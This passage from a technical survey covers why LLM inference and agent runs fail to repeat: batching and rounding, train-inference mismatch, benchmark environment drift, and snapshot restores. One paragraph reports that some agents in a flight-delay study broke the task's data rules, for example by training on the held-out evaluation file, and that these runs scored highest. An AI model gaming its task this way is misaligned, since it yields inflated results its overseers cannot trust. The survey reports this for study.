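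Full 32-bit computation doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast saves some of the memory by storing the weights in bf16 and converting each layer's weights to 32 bits just before the multiplication that needs them. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged. It does not guarantee identical bits, but unlike the kernel methods it also helps when the type of GPU changes.

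Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, changed the model instead of the server. They trained models to leave larger margins between the two leading tokens, so that rounding would change a greedy choice less often. The usual training loss, which rewards correct predictions, gets an extra penalty:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the usual loss, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the margin reaches the target m. To choose m, the researchers measured how much batching disturbs the margin and took a value that 99.9% of disturbances stay below. They doubled it because the leading score could fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

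They applied this to a model with half a billion parameters and compared the result with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at which batching changed the token | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that differed when run in a batch of 32 | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Problems solved | 35.94% | 33.06% |

The remaining flips were no less likely to be serious. They occurred at about the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125, because the penalty makes small margins less common without eliminating them and doesn't change the hardware's rounding. A server that checks only risky tokens would therefore need the same safety threshold as before. The benefit also disappeared on programming tasks. Weaker penalties reduced accuracy less, by as little as about 1.3 points, but also removed fewer flips.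 On this evidence, the method is a poor way to make reruns identical, at least for very small models.

In their measurements of one model, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens more than half of the margins shifted in batches of 8 or 16. A provider that tested a deterministic mode only on the longer texts could wrongly conclude that it had removed the nondeterminism.

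The methods also differ in which changes to the server a repeated request can survive.

| Method | Different requests in the batch | Different number of GPUs | Different GPU architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, including Detent's | Same bits | Can differ | Can differ |
| LLM-42 | Same tokens, if the request asks for it | Can differ | Can differ |
| Zhang and colleagues' fixed pattern | Same bits | Same bits | Can differ |
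| LayerCast | Usually the same text | Usually the same text | Usually the same text |
| Margin fine-tuning | The same text more often | Not tested | Not tested |

### Why developers pay for it

Much of this work has a purpose that has nothing to do with repeating an agent's run for a customer. Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes the well-scored answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues use a simple version of the update:

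θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a)], with a drawn from π_sample

Here θ is the model's weights, μ is the step size, and R(a) is the score of answer a. π_sample is the model as it runs on the server that generates the answers, and π_train is the model as the training software computes it. The method assumes that the two are the same. In practice, the server generates one token at a time, often across several GPUs, while the trainer processes whole answers at once with different kernels. The same weights therefore give different probabilities, so the trainer uses answers sampled from a slightly different model than the one it computes.

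Small differences of this kind can ruin a training run. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model's scores on mathematics problems collapsed partway through training, but training went smoothly when the server and the trainer agreed in every bit. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe that had collapsed in earlier work. With ordinary kernels, the average score fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the share of competition problems solved fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent in both the server and the trainer, the average score reached 0.843, and the run took 18% longer per token.

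*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the developers of the vLLM server and the training program TorchTitan, reports a milder effect. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a higher score in fewer steps when the two programs matched exactly. The matched run was 2.4 times slower, so it is unclear whether it saved any time.

These experiments show that exact agreement can prevent a collapse. In the lab's experiment, a standard statistical correction, which weights each answer by how the two sets of probabilities differ, also kept training stable. The experiments don't show how often ordinary training collapses, because Xin and colleagues picked a recipe with a known problem.

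Even a deterministic server can compute different token probabilities from the trainer's. When Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that used batch-invariant kernels, between 9.9% and 63.9% of tokens had bit-identical probabilities in both programs. All the probabilities matched only when both programs used the same kernels with the same constants, and generation then took just 3% longer per token.

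Developers also want repeatable training to help them find faults. DeepSeek says determinism makes it easier to trace the numerical cause of a sudden jump in the loss. LMSYS ran the same reinforcement-learning job twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical curves, though this required extra settings in the training software as well as a deterministic server.

### Who offers a deterministic mode

In late 2026, the main options were open-source. Anyone with suitable GPUs and an open model can run SGLang or vLLM in deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues have added Detent to both servers, but an engineer still has to supply batch-invariant kernels and write the selection rules. DeepSeek has published DeepGEMM, and Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 on SGLang. To provide stronger assurance, *Vosti* (2026) specifies what deterministic inference means and verifies an engine against that specification, but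 so far the engine runs on a single GPU.

Commercial services have been slower to offer bitwise reproducibility. EigenAI sells bit-identical outputs, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise them. DeepSeek's technical report describes how the company's kernels behave, but it does not promise customers of the paid service that a request will return the same text next month.

The second view's argument from cost is therefore weaker than it was when reproducible inference took several times as long as normal service. A provider that tunes its servers to their traffic can probably make every request independent of the others processed alongside it, with 4% to 17% more time per token. That estimate rests on one group's tests of open models on NVIDIA chips. A large provider with many models and fast-changing traffic may see a larger slowdown, and would have to keep the old constants, software and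 GPUs available for as long as it wanted to repeat old runs.

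## How far does a tiny numerical difference spread?

If tiny numerical differences never affect what an agent does, a provider has little reason to accept even a 4% overhead for deterministic inference. A supporter of the first view could then also say that an ordinary rerun, without special kernels, is close enough to the original to count as the same run. Both points depend on whether a change in the last digits of a score stays small.

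### When rounding changes a token

Under greedy decoding, a small change in the scores usually has no effect. Suppose again that an agent is choosing between Read, which scores 2.0, and Grep, which scores 1.9. If a different batch size lowers Read to 1.98, the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08 and the decoder still picks Read. If rounding lowers Read by 0.06 and raises Grep by 0.06, Grep leads by 0.02 and the agent searches the folder before it opens the file. With g for the margin and δ for the change that rounding makes to it, the choice flips when

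g + δ < 0

A flip therefore happens only when the margin is smaller than the rounding error. The new token then becomes part of the context, so the two runs continue from different texts. Their scores now differ as they would for two different prompts, by far more than rounding could produce. The two runs may still produce the same command.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how small the margin has to be for the leading token to change. They ran each text through a model with half a billion parameters, both alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions. They used fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16. The leading token changed in 62 predictions, or 0.19%, and all 62 had a margin below 0.05. Margins that small occurred in 4.3% of the predictions, and more than 95% of those kept the same leading token. Nothing changed when the researchers ran the texts alone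 a second time, so batching caused every flip.

The number format matters because it sets the size of the smallest possible change. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, which was the smallest change the researchers saw in that format. Steps in fp16 are an eighth as large. In a separate comparison over the same number of predictions, bf16 gave 320 flips, fp16 gave 45 and 32-bit numbers gave none.

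Coarse steps also create exact ties, because two different scores can round to the same stored number. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models in bf16 and fp16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs within one format matched in every bit, so any difference came from the format. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the points where those texts split, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two leading tokens tied exactly in bf16. At comparable points in the texts that matched, the median margin was about 5.9. Rounding errors had built up inside the network to a similar degree in both groups, so the margin was the difference between them.

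### A thousand answers to one question

Such flips add up over a longer text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time at temperature zero. The requests produced 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are correct and give nearly the same information. Most of the variety came later. The eight New York City texts can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 texts must include at least 72.

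These counts limit how often two runs match from beginning to end. The most common text occurred 78 times in 1,000, so the chance that a second run matches the first is at most 7.8%. With 80 different texts, the lowest possible chance is 1.25%, which would require all of them to be equally common. They weren't, so the chance was between 1.25% and 7.8%.

If two runs had the same chance d of diverging at every token, the chance M of a match over 1,000 tokens would be

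M = (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰

Setting M to 0.078 gives a d of about 0.26%, or one divergence every 390 tokens. Setting it to 0.0125 gives about 0.44%, or one every 230 tokens. An agent can generate 10,000 tokens in one task. At these rates, two such runs match with probability M¹⁰, which is at most about 1 in 120 billion.

The assumption of an even rate is crude. At an even rate, 23% to 36% of all pairs of runs would have split within the first 102 tokens, but none did. At the 103rd token, 1.6% of pairs split (2 × 0.992 × 0.008), which is four to six times the average rate. The risk is concentrated at a few close choices between tokens, and their number depends on what the model is writing, so a run that mostly produces routine code may contain few of them. The calculation also rests on one model, one prompt and one pattern of load. But even if the true rate were ten times lower, two 10,000-token runs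 would match no more often than the 1,000-token texts did, at most 8% of the time.

### Why long reasoning is worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues checked whether such splits change the answers as well as the wording. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, using two or four A100 or L40S GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32 problems. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations in bf16.

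| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 hard problems) | Accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems) | Length of an AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 1.0 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 1.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 119 tokens |

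The 9.2 points amount to only just under three AIME problems, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, accuracy changed by about one point even though the first model's text had diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, because a problem newly solved in one configuration offsets one newly missed.

Reasoning models vary more partly because they write more. Yuan and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the others, so each answer involved many more token choices. The leading candidates for each token were also closer in probability. At one point where the outputs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *MarginGate* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its method, which rechecks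 only tokens with small margins, had to recheck DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B more often than most of the other models, although the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B also needed frequent checks.

These results come from switching between server setups. A customer of a single service would normally see less variation, because mainly the batch size changes there.

A change in the text may not change whether the answer is correct. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in both number formats. Only 26.2% of the programs had identical text, but the test outcome was the same in 97.6% of cases. The model solves about half of these problems, so the agreement isn't explained by every program failing. On school mathematics, however, changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, for 19% of the problems.

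Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that differences matter when they carry over into later steps. They treat two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step uses. For a coding agent, these properties could include the tested behaviour, the files it changed and any new dependencies. By this standard, most of Du and colleagues' programs were equivalent, as far as the tests could show, but nearly a fifth of the mathematics answers were not.

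### Rounding when the model samples at random

Many agents sample their tokens at random, so rounding affects them by changing each token's probability rather than which token scores highest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) measured those probabilities directly for four models on four types of chip, including one made by Huawei. The researchers ran ten test questions in batches of 2 to 16, filled with other randomly chosen questions, and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared tokens only until one of the runs diverged, so the runs being compared always had the same context.

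About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred where the model was undecided, with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. The underlying logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference must come from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens and temperature 1, the leading token's probability is

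p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

and a small change in the margin g changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same rounding error therefore moves an even choice about 25 times as far as a nearly certain one.

Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that models differ in repeatability mainly because some have near-ties between possible next tokens more often or write longer answers. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made almost no difference to the size of the error. These results may not conflict, because the three groups compared different things.

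Rounding affects the choice between Read and Grep much less than sampling does. If rounding reduces the margin from 0.1 to 0.08, Read's probability at temperature 1 falls from 0.525 to 0.520.

- With greedy decoding, both runs pick Read.
- With sampling from the same seed, the runs differ only if the random number falls between 0.520 and 0.525, which happens 0.5% of the time.
- With sampling from new random numbers, the runs differ about half the time, and would do so without any rounding.

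In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recomputed a provider's tokens from the same context and seed to check whether it had run the model it advertised. More than 98% of the tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. Even at that rate, a long text is unlikely to match throughout. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, the chance of 100 matches in a row would be 13%.

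### The same agent on the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, whether they take similar paths, and whether they use similar amounts of computation and money. Studies that repeat agent runs find that paths vary much more than outcomes, but outcomes vary too.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports 1,140 runs across 19 tasks, all at temperature 1. Its simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so they caused none of the variation between runs. The order of tool calls varied less than the details passed to the tools. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when two runs had called the same tools in the same order. About 60% of first differences in behaviour appeared in the first two steps.

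Only some of these differences were associated with failure. Agents completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs when they called tools in a similar order each time, and in 61.2% when the order varied more. Differences in details, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relation to success. The study doesn't show that varying the order causes failure, because a hard or vague task could cause both.

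*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests mark as solved or not. The researchers ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on the whole benchmark, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten identical attempts were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

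That range looks small because the differences average out over hundreds of tasks. The runs disagreed far more on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt with one of the agent programs. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 37.4% of the tasks.

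In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task instead of 500. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran each of six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining from the same finished code changed its score by no more than about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents writing different code.

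Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file reserved for checking the results, and the seven highest-scoring runs were among them. Runs with identical setups can therefore differ in whether the agent follows its instructions. A single rerun of one of these agents would probably not have shown a violation.

Runs seem to vary most on longer, more complicated tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, runs varied most on tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple operations in one. Early choices, such as which application to open first, sent runs down different paths.

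### How much of this is rounding?

Most of these agents sampled at random, so rounding cannot explain all of their variation. Bjarnason and colleagues' comparison of normal sampling with greedy decoding partly separates the two causes. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler agent program, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token with normal sampling and at the 56th with greedy decoding. For the model Qwen3-32B, the first difference moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. Runs therefore split later without sampling, but still early.

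Greedy decoding did not make the results steadier. From the spread of benchmark scores one can estimate how often two runs disagree about a single task. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, two runs disagree about it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If outcomes on different tasks are independent, the variance σ² of the score over N tasks is the sum of all the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by N². The average share of tasks on which two runs disagree is then

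D = 2Nσ²

With the second agent program, the three models' standard deviations were 1.4 to 1.5 points at normal temperatures and 1.5 to 1.8 points at temperature zero. For 500 tasks, this means two runs disagreed on about 20% to 23% of tasks at normal temperatures and 23% to 32% at temperature zero. Ten runs per combination are too few to show that temperature zero increased the variation, but there is no sign that it reduced it. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with the simpler program from 31.4% to 20.4%.

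One likely reason is that a split has the same effect whatever caused it. Rounding can separate two runs only where the choice between tokens is close, but after that they diverge just as two sampled runs do. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the web framework Django support iteration. Two greedy runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

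This split occurred while the model was still reasoning, before it had issued any command. Changes in tools or files could not have caused it, and random sampling was off, so rounding is the only likely explanation. The split was as trivial as the choice between Queens and New York City, but one run failed and the other succeeded.

Differences after the split are harder to attribute. Once an agent starts running commands, its tools can add further differences, and none of these studies changes only the arithmetic while keeping everything else fixed.

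| Study | Random draws | Server arithmetic | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, ordinary kernels | Off | Can vary | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Same seed | Can vary | None |
| *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* | New each time | Can vary | Fixed |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, normal temperature | New each time | Can vary | Live |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature zero | Off | Can vary | Live |

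A cleaner experiment would run an agent repeatedly with greedy decoding and fixed tools, first on an ordinary server and then on one with batch-invariant kernels. If nothing else varied, the runs on the second server would all match, and the variation among runs on the first would measure the effect of rounding alone. Deterministic servers now make this experiment practical for open models.

The evidence so far shows that rounding alone can change which actions an agent takes and whether it succeeds. Over a long run, it will almost certainly change some of the text. How often it changes the outcome probably depends on the task. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of an agent's memory six times on a hosted model at temperature zero, and overall accuracy over 1,540 questions varied by less than one point. A small difference has fewer steps in which to grow when an agent answers a question from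 stored notes than when it repairs a large program.

Even without rounding, some agent runs would not repeat, because retries, time limits and outside services also differ between attempts, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out.

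## Can the environment be held still?

Suppose a provider serves an agent with batch-invariant kernels, the same weights and the same seed as last month. The agent's first model call repeats exactly, and the agent issues the same command. The command's result still depends on the environment. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no seed can stop a web page or a database row from changing or a service from timing out. Any such difference enters the context of the next model call.

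Much of the evidence about environment drift comes from benchmark maintainers. A benchmark's tasks are supposed to stay the same from year to year, so its maintainers notice when agents begin to fail for reasons unrelated to the agents.

### Web pages and remote services

OSWorld is a benchmark for agents that operate a real computer with mouse and keyboard. It has 361 tasks, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and a program checks the state of the machine after each one. The developers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Fifteen months later, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) described about 300 reported problems, which took about ten people two months to fix.

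Vague instructions caused some of the problems, but websites caused many others. One task required exporting results from speedtest.net as a file, an option the site had removed. The car rental company Budget had added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. NBA.com refused visitors from some regions. The team changed several checking programs to look at a page's address instead of its internal structure, replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, and marked the tasks most likely to break again.

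These repairs also changed the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over time are of uncertain value because the team keeps updating the instructions. The *OSWorld* project page asks researchers to compare results from the repaired version only with other new results, and in June 2026 it announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0.

Remote services can also disappear. ToolBench, released in 2023, tested whether models could use thousands of real online services through their APIs. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called those services again, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's access key no longer gave permission. They also reran four of the original experiments, and all four methods scored lower than originally reported.

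Missing services probably explain only part of that decline. The models' scores fell considerably when the researchers disabled 10%, 20% or 50% of a set of working tools. But ToolBench also used a language model as its judge, and its verdicts on which tasks were solvable were inconsistent. Three repetitions of one method scored 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5%.

### Packages, databases and clocks

Engineers usually protect software tasks from drift with containers. A container holds a program together with the files and libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, supplied a ready-made container image for each task. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) nevertheless reported that outside dependencies of nine tasks had changed since the benchmark was built. The images kept their own contents unchanged,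 but the agents had internet access. An agent that installs a package during its run gets whatever version the package index offers that day.

A database can change between runs because other people use it. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order before it decides on a refund. If a colleague issues the refund between two runs, the same lookup returns a different answer. The agent's own first run can also change the data. An agent that repaired a record on the first attempt, for example, would find nothing to repair on the second. Khatchadourian therefore advises experimenters to reset the simulated data between attempts whenever the tools can change it.

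Timing problems can arise over months or within seconds. Some OSWorld tasks asked agents to make bookings for dates that eventually passed or sold out, so the team extended the booking periods from four months to more than eight. In another task, a setup program presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor has not finished loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. On some cloud machines the word processor took a minute to open the first time, so a slow disk could change the agent's starting state.

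### Machine resources and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much the machine itself affects an agent's score. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster. Container software guarantees each container a certain amount of resources and kills it if it exceeds a second, separately set amount. The cluster used the benchmark's recommended amount for both, so a brief jump in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

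The engineers then ran the same Claude model, agent program and tasks under six resource settings, from that strict one to no limit.

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Limit three times as high | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resource limit prevented many crashes without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond threefold, the extra resources changed which solutions were possible. On a statistics task, some models first install many data-analysis packages. This works with generous memory, but under the strict limit the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Models that write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library can avoid the problem.

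The effect was smaller on the software problems in SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is less than the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical attempts. However, averaging over repeated attempts reduces random variation but not the effect of a difference in memory, which shifts every attempt in the same direction.

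Anthropic's engineers also saw scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when it is busy and slow replies can use up the time allowed for a task. They had not measured this effect, so it is weaker evidence than the memory experiments. Terminal-Bench has since repaired eight tasks whose limits were too tight for at least one valid solution. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, with the method the benchmark now uses to set its limits.

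### Other users and deliberate variation

Other people can affect an agent's tools, just as the number of other requests a hosted model is processing can change its arithmetic. The OSWorld team had stored its task files on Google Drive, including those needed to set up each machine. Whenever too many people downloaded the files, Google Drive temporarily blocked everyone's access to them. A researcher could therefore fail to start a task because other laboratories were running the same benchmark.

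Some services vary their answers on purpose. Ding and Wang (2026) note in *Grounded Scaling* that search engines shuffle their top results for variety and that recommendation systems mix in items to learn how users react. Many sites also run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to different visitors and comparing the results. Two agents that send the same request at the same moment can receive different pages, and their operators can't prevent this because the site's owner assigns the versions.

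### How engineers freeze an environment

Each kind of drift has a usual remedy, and each remedy leaves something out.

| What changes | How engineers hold it still | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Saved or simulated pages | Pages that nobody saved |
| Remote services | Recorded or simulated responses | Responses to new requests |
| Packages | A container image and a private copy of the package index | Anything downloaded from elsewhere |
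| Databases | A copy that they restore before each attempt | The real database, which other people keep using |
| Clocks | A fixed date and waits that end only when a program is ready | How long each step takes |
| Machine resources | Stated minimum and maximum amounts | The speed of the underlying machine |
| Other users | Private copies of files and servers | The load on a hosted model |
| A/B tests and shuffled results | A saved copy of one version | Which version a live site would show |

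Guo and colleagues combined recorded and simulated services to repair ToolBench. Their server handles each request in up to four steps:

1. It looks for a stored response to exactly the same request, meaning the same service with the same details.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If that call fails, a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a response based on the service's documentation and up to five real examples.
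4. The server stores the new response, so that the next identical request gets the same answer.

After filtering, the store held 164,980 responses in February 2024. Anyone using the same copy gets repeatable answers, but some of them, like some of Firefly's, never came from a real service.

The simulator is also a hosted model that its provider can retire. The later *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained its own models to stand in for more than 7,000 real services, and tuned one of them on about 110,500 examples of real calls collected by the earlier benchmark. A team that has the simulator's weights can keep it unchanged indefinitely. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) builds its tools on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. MCP makes the form of a request more stable, but a live server can still return something new.

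### What a snapshot saves

A full snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, includes its disk, its memory and the state of its processor. When an engineer restores it, every program continues from the instruction it had reached. Snapshots for coding agents often contain only the files and installed software, so the engineer has to restart any programs that were running. Neither kind of snapshot includes the computer at the other end of a network connection. A restored machine's clock also needs correcting, because it resumes from the time of the snapshot.

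A full snapshot also saves the internal state of the random-number generator, so the restored machine will draw the same numbers again. This helps with an exact rerun, but security engineers consider it a danger because much of cryptography depends on never reusing a random number.

Digital signatures show why. In a common scheme, a computer signs a message using its private key d and a fresh secret number k. If h is a numerical fingerprint of the message, and r is a public number computed from k, the signature contains

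s = (h + r·d) / k

where the arithmetic is done modulo a large fixed number. Suppose someone restores a machine twice from one snapshot, and the two copies sign different messages with the same k. An outsider who sees both signatures can subtract one equation from the other:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Everything on the right is public, so the outsider learns k and can then work out the private key:

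d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r

To prevent this, virtual-machine software such as Microsoft's Hyper-V gives a machine a new identifier when someone restores it, and recent versions of Linux mix that identifier into their random-number generator. Two machines restored from the same snapshot then draw different random numbers, which can reach an agent through its tools, for example when a command prints the random name of a temporary file. An engineer who wants an identical rerun has to switch this protection off and fix the generator's state. That is reasonable on a sealed test machine, where the cryptographic keys protect nothing of value, but unsafe on a machine that handles real accounts.

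### Forking software environments during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, tested how well restored environments work on a large scale. They were training a model with 14 billion parameters to repair software. Ordinary training of this kind tells the model only whether the finished repair passed its tests, not which of perhaps 50 steps helped. Their method compares selected steps with alternatives:

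1. The agent attempts a task, and the tests give the attempt a score of 1 or 0.
2. The software selects up to four steps at which the model was undecided, with a preference for steps that changed something.
3. For each selected step, it restores the environment to the moment before, makes the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end.
4. It subtracts the alternative's score from the original score. The difference becomes the credit for the original action.

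In one example, the agent had to fix a loss of numerical precision. In the original attempt, it read the test file at the third step, found the relevant setting and solved the task. In the alternative attempt, it read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file received a credit of 1 − 0 = 1. The researchers acknowledge that a single pair of attempts cannot prove that this step caused the difference in outcome.

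This comparison makes sense only if the restored environment behaves as the original would have. Li and colleagues call a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) forkable for h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions gives the same probabilities of outcomes from the restored state as from the original. If the environment is deterministic, the resulting states must be identical.

The researchers used three safeguards to get close to this. They applied the known correct repair to every candidate task and ran its tests three times, in separate sandboxes with different random seeds and test orders. They kept a task only if every test gave the same result each time. They also froze a copy of the package index, so that an installation returns identical files even if the packages have since changed. For the few tasks whose tests contact the web, they recorded each request and response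 and replayed them during training. They removed a task if any request did not match the recording.

The three-run filter discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. Most of the discarded tasks in the first collection had tests that depended on time zones or on the order in which a program reads out an unordered set, which can change each time Python starts. The filter kept 3,472 tasks, more than nine-tenths of the candidates, so by this standard the environment could be held fixed for most of these software tasks.

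However, the standard checks only whether tests pass, not what they print, so a task can qualify even if its tests print a different running time on every attempt. Three runs can also miss occasional failures. Khatchadourian calculates that if a result comes out one way 90% of the time and the other way 10%, three runs agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. A test suite that fails at random one time in ten would therefore usually get through. The filter also ran only the correct repair, and an agent's faulty repair may execute code whose results vary.

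Li and colleagues report that a little variation remained, mainly because some tests depend on the order in which the file system lists files. To find out how much such variation matters, they replaced the output of 5% or 10% of the replayed steps with one drawn at random from earlier runs of the same step. They then tested the trained models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified.

| Replayed steps with added noise | Problems solved |
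|---|---|
| None | 36.2% |
| 5% | 35.6% |
| 10% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary training, without forks | 33.4% |

At 10% noise, the method's advantage over ordinary training had halved, from 14 problems to seven. The decline is gradual, but the researchers trained only one model for each setting. In their main experiments, repeated training runs of the same method typically differed by 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the drop at 5% noise could be chance. The noise also had no consistent direction. The researchers note that averaging several alternatives would not correct an environment that always erred in the same way.

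Restoring environments also took a lot of compute. In the main experiments, the forks used 133 of the method's 321 GPU hours. In a smaller test, doubling the overhead of snapshots and replays cut the method's advantage from 2.8 points to 1.4, and at four times the overhead the advantage disappeared. At the actual overhead, with equal training time on the same machine, the method solved 41.7% of the problems, against 36.7% for ordinary training.

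### Closed sandboxes and open systems

Li and colleagues could restore these environments because the saved copy contained all the effects of the agent's file edits, commands and tests. An agent that sends mail, spends money or changes other people's systems also leaves effects outside the copy.

The difference is easier to see if the environment has two parts, E = (E_in, E_out), where E_in is what the snapshot contains and E_out is everything else. Suppose an engineer takes a snapshot at time t₁, lets the agent work until t₂, and then restores the snapshot. The second run starts from

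(E_in(t₁), E_out(t₂))

In a closed sandbox, restoring the agent's saved state recreates the original starting point, because E_out plays no part in the run. In an open system, it combines the old state with the current E_out, a combination the first run never encountered. For example, suppose an agent orders a spare part at noon and its operator then restores it to its state from that morning. The agent's files show no order, but the supplier has already packed the part. If the agent runs again, it may order a second one.

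Some services guard against this by asking customers to attach a unique number to each order, so that the supplier can ignore a repeat. This works after a restore if the snapshot already contains the number or the machine draws the same random numbers again, because the second order then carries the same number. If the restored machine draws fresh random numbers, as security engineers recommend, the second order looks new and the supplier sends another part. The safest design is to choose the order number before taking the snapshot.

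The other effects are harder to undo. A refund returns the money, but it is a second transaction and does not remove the first. The recipient of a message may have read it and acted on it. Colleagues may have built on a change the agent made to a shared program. Restoring the agent's machine does not reverse these effects, though an operator can sometimes reverse them with other people's cooperation.

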